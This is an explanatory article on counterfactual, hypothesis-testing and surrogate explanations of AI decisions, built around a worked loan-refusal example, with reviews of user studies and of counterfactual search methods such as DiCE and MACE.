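# Counterfactual, Hypothesis-Testing and Surrogate Explanations of AI Systems

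## What is a factual explanation, and what are the alternatives?

An explanation of an AI system tells a person why the system gives the outputs it gives. A common kind is the factual explanation, which identifies what actually produced a particular output, such as an applicant's low income, the symptoms that weighed most in a diagnosis, or the rule that applied. Researchers have proposed three alternatives. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. A hypothesis-testing explanation starts with something the user already believes about the system or the case being decided, and supplies evidence for or against it. A surrogate explanation uses a simpler model that imitates the system's outputs, so that a person can work out what the system will do.

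The system being explained is usually a model, which in machine learning means a function from inputs to outputs. The input might be the facts about one loan applicant, and the output a decision. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes how a training procedure usually produces such a function by adjusting it until its outputs fit a set of past cases with known answers. The resulting function can be hard to interpret. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) calls a model a black box when the observer does not know its internals, or knows them but cannot interpret them. Many explanation methods therefore account for the outputs of a model that has already been trained, sometimes only by supplying inputs and observing the outputs.

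### One refusal, explained several ways

A lender's model takes two numbers about each applicant: g, which is income minus debt in thousands, and t, which is years in the current job. It approves an applicant when t is at least 2 and g is at least 20. It also approves anyone whose g is at least 40, regardless of t. It refuses everyone else. Ana has an income of 45 and a debt of 20, so her g is 25, and she has been in her job for one year. The model refuses her. She is applicant A in this table of ten applicants.

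| Applicant | g | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Ana) | 25 | 1 | refuse |
| B | 25 | 3 | approve |
| C | 50 | 1 | approve |
| D | 10 | 5 | refuse |
| E | 35 | 1 | refuse |
| F | 35 | 4 | approve |
| G | 15 | 1 | refuse |
| H | 60 | 6 | approve |
| I | 22 | 2 | approve |
| J | 5 | 0 | refuse |

Ana sees only the refusal, so to her the model is a black box. Anyone who knows the lender's rules can use them to check an explanation of the refusal.

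One form of factual explanation is the rule trace, a record of the rules that a program applied to the case. It goes back to expert systems, programs that reason from explicit if-then rules. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, repeat a textbook case in which a user asks why a tax cut is appropriate. The program replies that a tax cut requires high inflation and trade deficits, and that both are present. A trace for Ana would show that the model refused her because she has been in her job for less than two years and her g is below 40.

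A feature attribution is a factual explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. One popular way to calculate these numbers, among many, is the Shapley value from game theory. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average over the ten applicants is 0.5 and Ana's result is 0, so g and t together must account for a drop of 0.5. If all ten applicants had Ana's t of 1 but kept their own g, only C and H would pass, and the average would fall to 0.2. If they had Ana's g of 25 but kept their own t, five would pass, and the average would stay at 0.5. Switching to Ana's t therefore lowers the average by 0.3 if it is done before switching to her g, and by 0.5 if it is done after. The average of the two is 0.4, and the same calculation for g gives 0.1. Ana's explanation would be that her time in the job contributed −0.4 and her money −0.1. The calculation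 runs the model on people who do not exist, such as one with H's 60 thousand and Ana's single year, but the figures describe the contribution of Ana's own values. They also depend on which applicants she is compared with.

A shorter, counterfactual explanation of the same refusal is that the model would have approved Ana if she had been in her job for two years, with everything else unchanged. This is one of several counterfactuals. For example, a g of 40 would also have been enough, which she could have reached by earning 60 or owing only 5. Wachter and colleagues give a general form that starts with a factual explanation: the model gave a certain score because certain variables had certain values. The counterfactual adds that if those variables had had other values, and all the rest had stayed constant, the score would have been different. Ideally the change is as small as possible, and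 software looks for it by searching among inputs close to the original. Definitions still vary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists possible requirements for a counterfactual, including that it consist of parts of the original input (Ana's t = 1, the value that must change) and that it share nothing with the original input (t = 2, the value that must replace it).

A user can test a hypothesis about the model or about the world. A model hypothesis is a claim about how a model behaves that running the model could show to be false. Suppose Ana suspects that the model refuses everyone with less than two years in the job. Applicant C, whom the model approves at t = 1, shows that she is wrong. The lender's loan officer has a different belief to test, that Ana would repay. Many decision aids would give the officer an answer and explain it, which is called recommendation-driven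 support. Hypothesis-driven support, or evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against the options the user is considering, without necessarily recommending one. For example, Ana's surplus of 25 thousand might count towards repayment and her single year in the job against it. Such a tool needs records of who repaid earlier loans, which the lender's two rules don't provide. It gives the officer evidence about Ana more than an account of why the model refused her.

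An engineer usually builds a surrogate by running the system on many inputs and fitting a simpler model to the results. For the lender, the surrogate could be a single rule: approve anyone with at least two years in the job. Under this rule, Ana is rejected because she has only one. A surrogate's fidelity is the rate at which its outputs match the system's on a stated set of inputs. This rule matches the lender's model for eight of the ten applicants in the table, all but C and D, so its fidelity there is 80 per cent. Ana had earlier put forward half of this rule as a hypothesis about every applicant, and C alone was enough to refute it. The rule can still be useful as a surrogate because an approximation can have several exceptions.

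### Two senses of "factual"

"Factual" can mean *about the actual case* or *strictly true of the system*, a property that philosophers call factivity. The two senses are easy to confuse, and the alternatives to factual explanation differ in which sense they depart from.

A counterfactual describes a case that differs from the actual one. Ana has not been in her job for two years, so a statement about what would have happened if she had been is about someone slightly different. The statement can still be literally true of the model, because the model outputs an approval when given g = 25 and t = 2. This involves no approximation, and a sceptic can repeat the test.

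Such a sentence does not establish how things work outside the model. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who believes that a person is trustworthy because the person is a Capricorn. The belief would change if the person had been born under a different sign, so the counterfactual is true of the believer whether or not star signs affect honesty. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that unless a counterfactual is based on a causal model, the reader should take it as a description of the system's decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the output flips. Ana's counterfactual places her on one side of that line, but it does not guarantee that her debt or the lender's model will be the same a year from now.

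Surrogates are not strictly true. The one-rule surrogate is about the real Ana and gets her output right, but it is false of the lender's model, which turns down D, who has five years in a job. Räz reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects approximate explanations for this reason and recommends models simple enough to read directly. Räz is more tolerant. The complete history of an output, with all the training data and every training step, would be perfectly factive, but nobody could take it in, so an explanation that a person can grasp often requires some distortion. He agrees with Rudin where a readable model predicts as well as the black box.

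An explanation can also depart from both the actual case and the actual model. LORE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, fits a small decision tree to a black box's behaviour around one case and derives the explanation from the tree. In their illustration, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The tree yields a rule that denies loans of more than 5,000 to applicants aged 25 or under with no job, and two counterfactual rules, one of which would grant the loan to a clerk with a car. That rule is true of the tree, but we would have to run the black box to find out whether it would also lend to the clerk.

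An explanation is faithful when it reports what actually influenced the system's output. A factual explanation mentions only things that happened, but it can still be unfaithful. A feature attribution may come from an approximation, and a person or a program can name a real feature of the input that had no influence on the output.

Papers use the term "factual explanation" in different ways. *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an example similar to the case being explained, often one from the data set. For Ana, that might be applicant E, who has also been in the job for a year and was also refused. Such an example fits the wider meaning, an account of what produced the output, only if Ana's similarity to E reflects how the model reached its decision.

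### The questions users ask

Researchers in human-computer interaction have sorted explanations by the question each one answers. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses a list that Lim and Dey drew up ten years earlier for context-aware software. The list includes *why*, *why not*, *what if* and *how to*, as well as requests to see the inputs, the outputs and the system's certainty. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) adds "What will it do next?" and links this question to the trust that comes from finding a system predictable. Ana could ask four of these questions about her refusal, and each would call for a different kind of explanation.

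| Question | In Ana's words | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did the model refuse me? | Factual explanation |
| Why not? | Why did it not approve me, and what would have? | Counterfactual explanation |
| What if? | Suppose I had paid off half my debt? | Running the model, as in a hypothesis test |
| What will it do next? | My brother has four years in his job. Will he get a loan? | Surrogate model |

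Halving the debt would bring Ana's g to 35, making her identical to applicant E, who is refused, so she would be refused too. If she had first committed to the view that halving the debt would be enough, the *what if* would have tested a hypothesis. The surrogate predicts an approval for her brother, which will be right unless his g is below 20. Researchers measure how much an explanation helps people predict a system's outputs by asking them to make predictions with and without it.

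*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) has the longest list, a question bank with nine categories: input, output, performance, how (the model works overall), why, why not, what if, how to be that (what would have to change for another result) and how to still be this (what could change without affecting the result). Mertes and colleagues describe two relatives of the counterfactual that suit the last category. A semifactual moves the input towards the boundary without crossing it. For example, the model would have refused Ana even if she had earned 59. An alterfactual changes irrelevant features as much as possible. Ana's postcode, for instance, could be any in the country, since the model never receives it.

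Liao and colleagues also matched explanation methods to questions. Attributions for a single prediction answer *why*, and counterfactual features answer *why*, *why not* and *how to be that*. A decision tree that approximates the whole model answers *how*, but it only sometimes answers the questions about individuals. The approximation may not cover a given person, as the one-rule surrogate does not cover C and D. Lim and colleagues knew of no attributions that served a user who wanted to predict or control a system. For example, a score of −0.4 does not tell Ana how many more years she needs.

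The bank is biased towards questions that existing algorithms could answer, because Liao and colleagues wrote it to fit those algorithms. They then tried the questions out on 20 designers and other product staff at IBM, who spoke on behalf of their users. Of the 170 user questions that came up in the interviews, 124 fell under the bank's categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as peculiar to one product. None of the nine categories covers requests to check a belief that the user already holds, although Liao and colleagues mention an older system, AQUA, whose taxonomy of questions included hypothesis verification.

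### Is every "why" a "why not"?

The division between *why* and *why not* is less firm than the lists suggest. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed how people explain things to one another, starting from more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His main conclusion was that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. Miller calls what happened the fact and the unrealised alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when the foil is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

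In the applicant table, too, the explanation depends on the foil. Ana and B have the same g, so time in the job explains why the model refused Ana and approved B. Ana and C have the same t, so money explains why it refused Ana and approved C. A factual explanation that ignores the foil may give the wrong one of these reasons, or give both to someone who needed only one.

Miller warns against confusing the foil with the counterfactual that philosophers use to analyse causes. The foil is a different outcome (Ana gets the loan), whereas the causal counterfactual is a different cause (Ana has a second year in her job). A counterfactual explanation combines the two by describing a change to the input that would produce the foil.

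Miller's other findings also apply to factual explanations. People select one or two causes from very many, and their selection is biased. They find statistics unsatisfying without a cause behind them, so Ana would get little from hearing that the model refused four of the five applicants with under two years in the job. They also explain things in conversation, fitting what they say to what they think the listener believes. This evidence is about how people explain mostly everyday events to each other. Miller extends it to software using other researchers' argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same sort of explanation from them.

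Räz disputes the claim that all explanations are contrastive. Someone may only want to know which input led to the output, perhaps to check whether the lender had the right figures. Or someone may ask what the function is. If the function is simple enough, describing it answers the question completely without a foil, and every counterfactual follows from the description. Ana's lender, for example, could print its two rules in its letter. If the function is too complex to grasp, people have to rely on approximations or particular counterfactuals.

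He also objects that a contrast excludes other questions. Asking what Ana would have to change means treating the model as fixed. She may prefer to ask why the lender uses this model, and why changing jobs last year should matter for an applicant with a surplus of 25 thousand.

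## Why look beyond factual explanations?

Ana's lender could attach a factual explanation to every output of its model, but there are two arguments that Ana and the loan officer would often need something else. The practical argument is that people who see a system's answer with an explanation often make no better decisions than people who see only the answer. The philosophical argument is that understanding a system means being able to say what it would do in other cases, and a report on one case rarely makes this possible.

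### Do explained answers lead to better decisions?

In most decision support, a system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Explanations are usually meant to help the person accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The practical argument for looking beyond factual explanations is that they often fail to do this and sometimes make people more likely to accept wrong answers. If that is true, designers who want better decisions have a reason to try another form of support.

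In early experiments, people given AI recommendations with explanations decided more accurately than people working alone, which seemed to contradict the empirical claim. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) re-examined these studies and found that the AI alone was more accurate still. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate, people who defer to it more will score higher, whether or not they understand the explanation.

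Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. About 100 people completed each version of a task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written justification.

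On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the highlights were right 88 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a researcher chose the highlights by hand. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right but less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes and so learned to rely on the AI less.

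Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a comparable experiment in 2022 with professional fraud analysts and real online purchases. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. The analysts saw the 112 features of each transaction and a model's estimate of the probability of fraud. In three arms of the study, they also saw the six features with the largest attributions, calculated by a different method in each arm. Each arm covered 500 transactions. When the analysts had the model's score but no explanation, wrong decisions cost 9.2 per cent of achievable revenue. With explanations, the loss was 9.7, 10.0 or 11.6 per cent, depending on the method. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily (6.8 to 11.2 per cent for the score alone), so the explanations may have done no harm, or may even have helped slightly.

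### How closely do people read explanations?

People may not read the explanations closely enough to benefit. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then after seeing the suggestion of an AI that was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Most of the 283 people in the analysis also saw how much each fact about the student had counted in the AI's suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

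The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87 per cent of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. In 45 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent once they saw the AI's suggestions, so they were not simply careless. They spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with their own first choice as on one that did not. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everybody, so the 87 per cent figure probably exaggerates how little people read when they have a reason to.

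When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched in 77 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and 73 per cent of those where it was wrong, so the explanations hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. This analysis was exploratory, however. Spillner and colleagues also tested the text and the highlights in separate rounds with different systems, so the formats are hard to compare.

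Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw Shapley attributions for single cases tended to overrate their understanding and to generalise from those cases, usually wrongly. This could easily happen with the lender's model. Ana's attribution was −0.4 for her time in the job and −0.1 for her money, so someone might conclude that time generally matters more. But for applicant D, who has five years in a job and a g of only 10, the same calculation gives +0.1 for time and −0.6 for money.

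An interface can make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared explained recommendations with three designs that withheld or delayed the AI's answer, including one that asked people to decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did, but people liked them less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to give it up, so asking people to decide first could also increase under-reliance.

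These designs changed the timing of the recommendation, whereas switching from a factual to a counterfactual explanation would change the explanation's content. The result is therefore most directly evidence against showing a recommendation first, a practice Miller later criticized in arguing for evaluative AI.

### How much could an explanation have helped?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when they are easy enough to check. The loan officer could compare Ana's recorded debt with her bank statement in a minute. But to check that her time in the job contributed −0.4, the officer would have to run the model on many combinations of other people's figures, and might reasonably prefer to trust the model or ignore it.

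Some tasks also leave an explanation little to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, calculate how much it could add at best. They describe a decision by the available actions, the possible states of the world, and a score u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s. The officer can lend or refuse, and Ana either would repay or would not. Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal reader who knows how likely each state is, given any information V, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. This reader's average score is

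R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ].

The inner expectation is the average score for an action, given what the reader has seen. The outer expectation averages over everything the reader might see. With no information about individuals, the ideal reader must take the same action for everyone, and scores R(∅) on average. If X is everything in the applicants' files, then R(X) − R(∅) is how much a perfect reading of the files raises the average score.

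Suppose six in ten loan applicants would repay, and a loan officer scores 1 for each correct forecast and 0 for each wrong one. Forecasting repayment for everyone would score 0.6 on average. If an ideal reader of the applicants' files would average 0.8, the files can raise the average score by up to 0.2. An officer who already averages 0.75 can gain at most 0.05 from any explanation, and an experiment with a few hundred decisions would probably fail to detect a gain that small.

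Software computes an explanation from the input and the output, so the explanation contains no further information about Ana. It can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the input and output. Most people don't, but some tasks leave them more room to improve than others.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to the review data of Bansal and colleagues. They found that nearly all the explanations added almost no information about whether a review was positive beyond what people's own judgements already conveyed. They conclude that doing this calculation in advance would have predicted the null result. The fraud experiment may be similar. Martin and colleagues trained machine-learning models to detect fraud from the information the analysts had seen, and these models did not do significantly better with the explanations either.

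Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, which people did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the gain may therefore have come from something other than the content of the explanation, perhaps from people deferring more to an AI that was more accurate than they were. Bansal and colleagues made the same objection to the early studies.

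Null results on easy tasks are therefore weak evidence of what explanations could do on harder ones. Still, Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which they describe as covering 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, that found explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Designers can't assume that explaining a recommendation will improve decisions, so they need to test it on the task they have in mind.

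Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information that doesn't help people verify the answer can still change how they decide. For example, the officer can't use a warning that the model is often wrong to check whether Ana would repay, but may look harder at what is known about her because of it.

### Understanding as knowing what would happen in other cases

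Someone might want to understand a system without having a decision to make. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez repeats an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who says that carbon dioxide causes global warming is right, but she may have memorised the answer. To understand global warming, she needs to grasp how carbon dioxide produces it.

"Grasp" is vague, so Páez turns to a testable definition by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski. They define understanding something as being able to say what would have happened if things had been different, and how to bring about a different result. A report that covers only the actual case does not by itself enable anyone to do this, so by this definition it is not enough for understanding.

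Ana's attribution fails the test because she cannot work out from its two numbers what the model would do with other figures. The rule trace does better, since she can infer from it that the model would also refuse E, who has a g of 35 and one year in the job. But the trace omits the requirement that applicants with two years have a g of at least 20, because Ana met it, so she could not predict from the trace that the model refuses D. If the lender printed both its rules in full, she could predict every output. The argument therefore applies to explanations confined to one case, but not to a factual explanation that includes enough of the general rule.

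This rests on the philosopher James Woodward's manipulationist account of causation and explanation. As *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) summarises it, X causes Y if manipulating X changes the value of Y or the probabilities of its values. For Woodward, an explanation of why Y has its actual value must include the actual value of X and a generalisation that relates changes in X to changes in Y. The generalisation must give the correct value of Y in the actual case and for at least one change to X that would make Y different.

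An explanation of this form for Ana would be: "Among applicants with a g of at least 20 but below 40, the model approves those with two years or more in the job and refuses the others. Your g is 25 and you have one year." This is correct for A, B, E, F and I in the table, and it shows how the output depends on time in the job. Woodward also prefers causal relationships that still hold when many background circumstances change, but the dependence on time in the job holds only within this range of g.

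A single counterfactual does not meet Woodward's requirement either. Ana learns that two years would have been enough for her, and may conclude that two years are enough for anybody, which D shows to be false. Páez makes this complaint about the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, which show how to change the output but not why it changes. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) in which people who saw counterfactuals with a system's advice were no better at identifying the decisive factor, or at predicting the system's advice in new situations, than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules identified the factor more often, but did not predict better.

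Páez prefers surrogate models, such as small decision trees, because a user can follow the branches that lead to other outputs. He asks only that a surrogate be true enough for its purpose.

The weakest step in the argument is equating understanding with the ability to predict. If Ana had a table of every possible input and its output, she could look up what the model would do for anyone and still not see why. The ability to handle other cases may be necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Defenders of counterfactuals can also reject understanding as the aim. Páez himself notes that Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand".

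### When the actual cause matters

Yao uses the manipulationist account to argue for explanatory pluralism, the view that people ask for several kinds of explanation and that no kind replaces the others. He sorts explanations by whether they concern a particular case or something general, and whether they concern the model's mechanism or its social setting. The table adds remarks about the lender to show what each kind might look like.

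| Kind of explanation | What it provides | At Ana's lender | Yao's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The mechanisms behind a particular output | Ana's single year weighed most | Shapley values, saliency maps |
| Expectation | Stable generalisations about the model | Nobody with a g of 40 or more is refused | Interpretable models, robustness |
| Explication | An output that a particular person can understand | A refusal letter in plain words | Interface design, "what-if" tools |
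| Role | A justification of the model's place in its social setting | Who reviews refusals, and under what rules | Human review, regulation |

The philosophical argument is mostly for expectation-explanations. In Yao's scheme, diagnosis is still necessary alongside them. Even when people know from a model's design what to expect of it, someone still has to check that it is working correctly, and an easily understood explanation still has to match the mechanism that produced the output.

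Suppose a clerk recorded Ana's debt as 20 thousand instead of 2 thousand. With the correct debt, her g is 43, and the model would have approved her. The model would also have approved the recorded application with a second year in the job, but if she followed that advice, she would wait a year for no reason. A list of the figures the model used would let her find the mistake. Someone who has to correct an error or assign responsibility for it needs to know what happened in that case.

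An audit can need the factual account too. Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one of them on data that included toxic comments, and tested how well an auditor could tell them apart. The explanations listed the internal features that mattered most when a model processed a given text. An ideal reader could learn nearly as much from three features as from anything else available, but the language model used in place of a human auditor gained only 2 to 4 percentage points in accuracy from seeing three to five features.

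Diagnosis also has limits, which Yao illustrates by comparing it to reading the flight recorder after a plane crash. The recorder preserves the aircraft's state, but investigators also examine the crew, maintenance and regulations before recommending changes. Yao suggests calling methods such as Shapley values "AI model diagnostics" so that people do not treat them as full explanations. He thinks accountability needs both diagnostic and role explanations.

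The weaknesses of factual explanations do not show that the alternatives work better. One version of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for both possible answers, which is close to hypothesis-driven support except that people still saw the AI's recommendation. This version did not significantly improve on the confidence figure either. The limit that Guo and colleagues calculate also applies to counterfactuals and surrogates, because both come from the same inputs and outputs. In their biopsy example, showing the most similar patient with the opposite prediction was more informative than an attribution, but so was showing the most similar one with the same prediction.

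The philosophical argument gives a clearer reason to prefer surrogates and tests of hypotheses about many cases, because both can show a person how the output varies. It gives less support to a single counterfactual, which adds only one case to the one Ana already knows.

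## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how is one found?

A counterfactual explanation adds one case to the case a person already knows, so the choice of case matters. Any one of three changes would have led the lender's model to approve Ana: an income of 60, a debt of 5, or a second year in her job. To choose among such changes, Wachter and colleagues look for the closest possible world in which the output is different. Much of the technical work on counterfactuals concerns how to define "closest", and several of the objections concern who gets to define it.

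### Searching for the nearest input

To train a model, software usually holds the past cases fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered input x′, and y′ is the desired score. The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired score, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and d is the distance between the two inputs. If λ is small, the best solution to the formula is an input that is almost unchanged and still has the wrong score. The software therefore repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target. A single search may find an input that is better than similar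 inputs but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as extra counterfactuals.

The distance has to combine changes in different units, such as thousands of income and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature k by that feature's typical spread, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

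MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values and the median. In the table of ten applicants, the median time in the job is 1.5 years and the median distance from 1.5 is 1 year, so the MAD of t is 1. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less when the feature varies a lot between people. A few extreme applicants barely affect the MAD, which is why Wachter and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation.

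The table does not list income and debt separately, so we assume a spread of 10 for income and 5 for debt. The third column below shows the distances for Ana's three options with these spreads. The last column shows the distances if the spread of income is 20 instead.

| Change | Size of change | Distance, income spread 10 | Distance, income spread 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 45 to 60 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
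| Debt from 20 to 5 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Time in job from 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an income spread of 10, the nearest change is to time in the job, and the lender tells Ana that she needed a second year. With a spread of 20, the nearest change is to income, and the lender tells her that she needed to earn 60. The spread could double just because the lender measured it over all its customers rather than over recent applicants, so Ana would get different advice even though neither she nor the model had changed.

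The nearest counterfactual also depends on how the changes are added up. Suppose Ana's time in the job has to stay at one year, so that she needs a g of 40. Under the formula above, the nearest counterfactual raises her income by 15 and leaves her debt unchanged. If the formula squared each scaled change before adding, changing both features would give a smaller distance, and the nearest counterfactual would be an income of 57 and a debt of 17. Adding the scaled changes without squaring them tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

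Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance affects counterfactuals, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for five students to get an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the search gave race fractional and negative values, although the data code it as 0 or 1. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, whereas the five students' real averages ran from 2.4 to 3.7. With absolute differences divided by the MAD, the search changed only exam scores and race. For example, one black student would have received an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

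This result shows that the network's prediction for that student depends on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the model ignores that feature. The counterfactuals for the white students did not change their race, even though the same network made the predictions.

Searches of this kind usually follow the slope of the model's score. Ana's model has no slope because its output jumps from refuse to approve. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) points out that slope-following methods need smooth models and distances, and cannot guarantee finding the nearest answer. Its method, MACE, translates the model and the distance into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying all the formulas.

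Another approach finds any counterfactual and then improves it. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes a tool of this type, CFNOW, which handles tables, images and text by converting them into table-like features. The result can depend on which value the search restores first. Suppose a search for Ana begins with applicant H's values, a g of 60 and six years in the job. If it restores Ana's own time in the job first, it can then lower g only to 40. If it restores her g first, it can then lower the time in the job to two years. The second counterfactual is nearer to Ana when distance is measured with the original spreads.

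### Sparsity, plausibility and diversity

Closeness alone can produce poor explanations, so later methods add other requirements, such as sparsity, which means changing few features. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) treats closeness as one requirement for a counterfactual and sparsity as a further property that makes it easier to interpret. The two can conflict, since several small changes may add up to a smaller distance than one large change.

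A counterfactual must also be plausible, which roughly means that the altered input could be a real case. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense. They also cite Laugel and colleagues, who found that up to 36 per cent of the counterfactuals from some methods fall outside the range of the data. Some methods avoid implausible counterfactuals by favouring regions where real cases are common, and others return the nearest real case that got the other output.

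For Ana, the nearest real case is applicant I, who had a g of 22 and two years in the job. The spread of g in the table is 10, so applicant I's distance from Ana is 0.3 for money plus 1 for time. Applicant I is certainly plausible, but the comparison also includes a drop of 3 thousand in Ana's surplus, which does not help her get approved.

A third addition is diversity, since a person who can't act on one suggestion may be able to act on another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a widely used method called DiCE, which searches for a set of k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together. It minimises

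(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The yloss term penalizes counterfactuals that don't reach the desired output y. It falls to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold, because pushing the score to 1 would require larger changes than the person needs. The next term is the counterfactuals' average distance from the original input. The last term rewards diversity. K is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and each entry is 1/(1 + the distance between the two counterfactuals). Its determinant, det(K), is 0 when two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart.

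For two counterfactuals, det(K) is 1 minus the square of the entry that compares them. With the original spreads and with distances added up as before (DiCE averages them over the features), the pair t = 2 and t = 2.1 has an average distance from Ana of 1.05 and a det(K) of about 0.17. The pair t = 2 and an income of 60 has an average distance of 1.25 and a det(K) of about 0.92. On distance alone, the two nearly identical suggestions about her job would win. With the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the totals are 0.35 and −0.29. The lower total wins, so the method prefers the second pair, which gives her a real choice.

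After finding counterfactuals, DiCE makes them sparser by restoring features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the counterfactual's output stays the same. Users can also limit the range of a feature or forbid changes to it. Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets about income, loans, credit and bail. Nearly all its suggestions changed the output, even when DiCE generated ten at a time. On one of the loan data sets, the suggestions were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as those of simpler methods, but also further from the original input.

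Some of the suggestions were of little use as advice. The income model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman who had finished high school would earn no more than 50,000 dollars. One counterfactual gave her a master's degree, made her 65 and married, and changed her sex. This is absurd as a suggestion to her, but it may reveal that the model depends on sex, which its builders should look into.

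### Related explanations, and five kinds of counterfactual

Several related terms are easy to confuse with "counterfactual". A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that changes the output, whereas semifactual ("even if") and alterfactual explanations describe changes that leave the output as it was. A contrastive explanation in Miller's sense need not describe any change to the input, but some technical papers use the term for a smallest set of features whose values must change to get another output.

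Counterfactuals also differ in how far they apply beyond the person who receives them. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Leila Amgoud and Martin Cooper set out nine formal requirements and prove which can hold together. The compatible combinations yield five types of counterfactual. A necessary reason is something in the actual input whose absence would change the output, and a sufficient reason is something whose presence would change it. The last column applies their definitions to Ana's refusal.

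| Type | What it identifies | For Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that every input with this output has | None, since refused applicants have no value in common |
| Local necessary | Part of her input that would change the output whatever replaced it | None, since the model would also refuse her at t = 0 or g = 24 |
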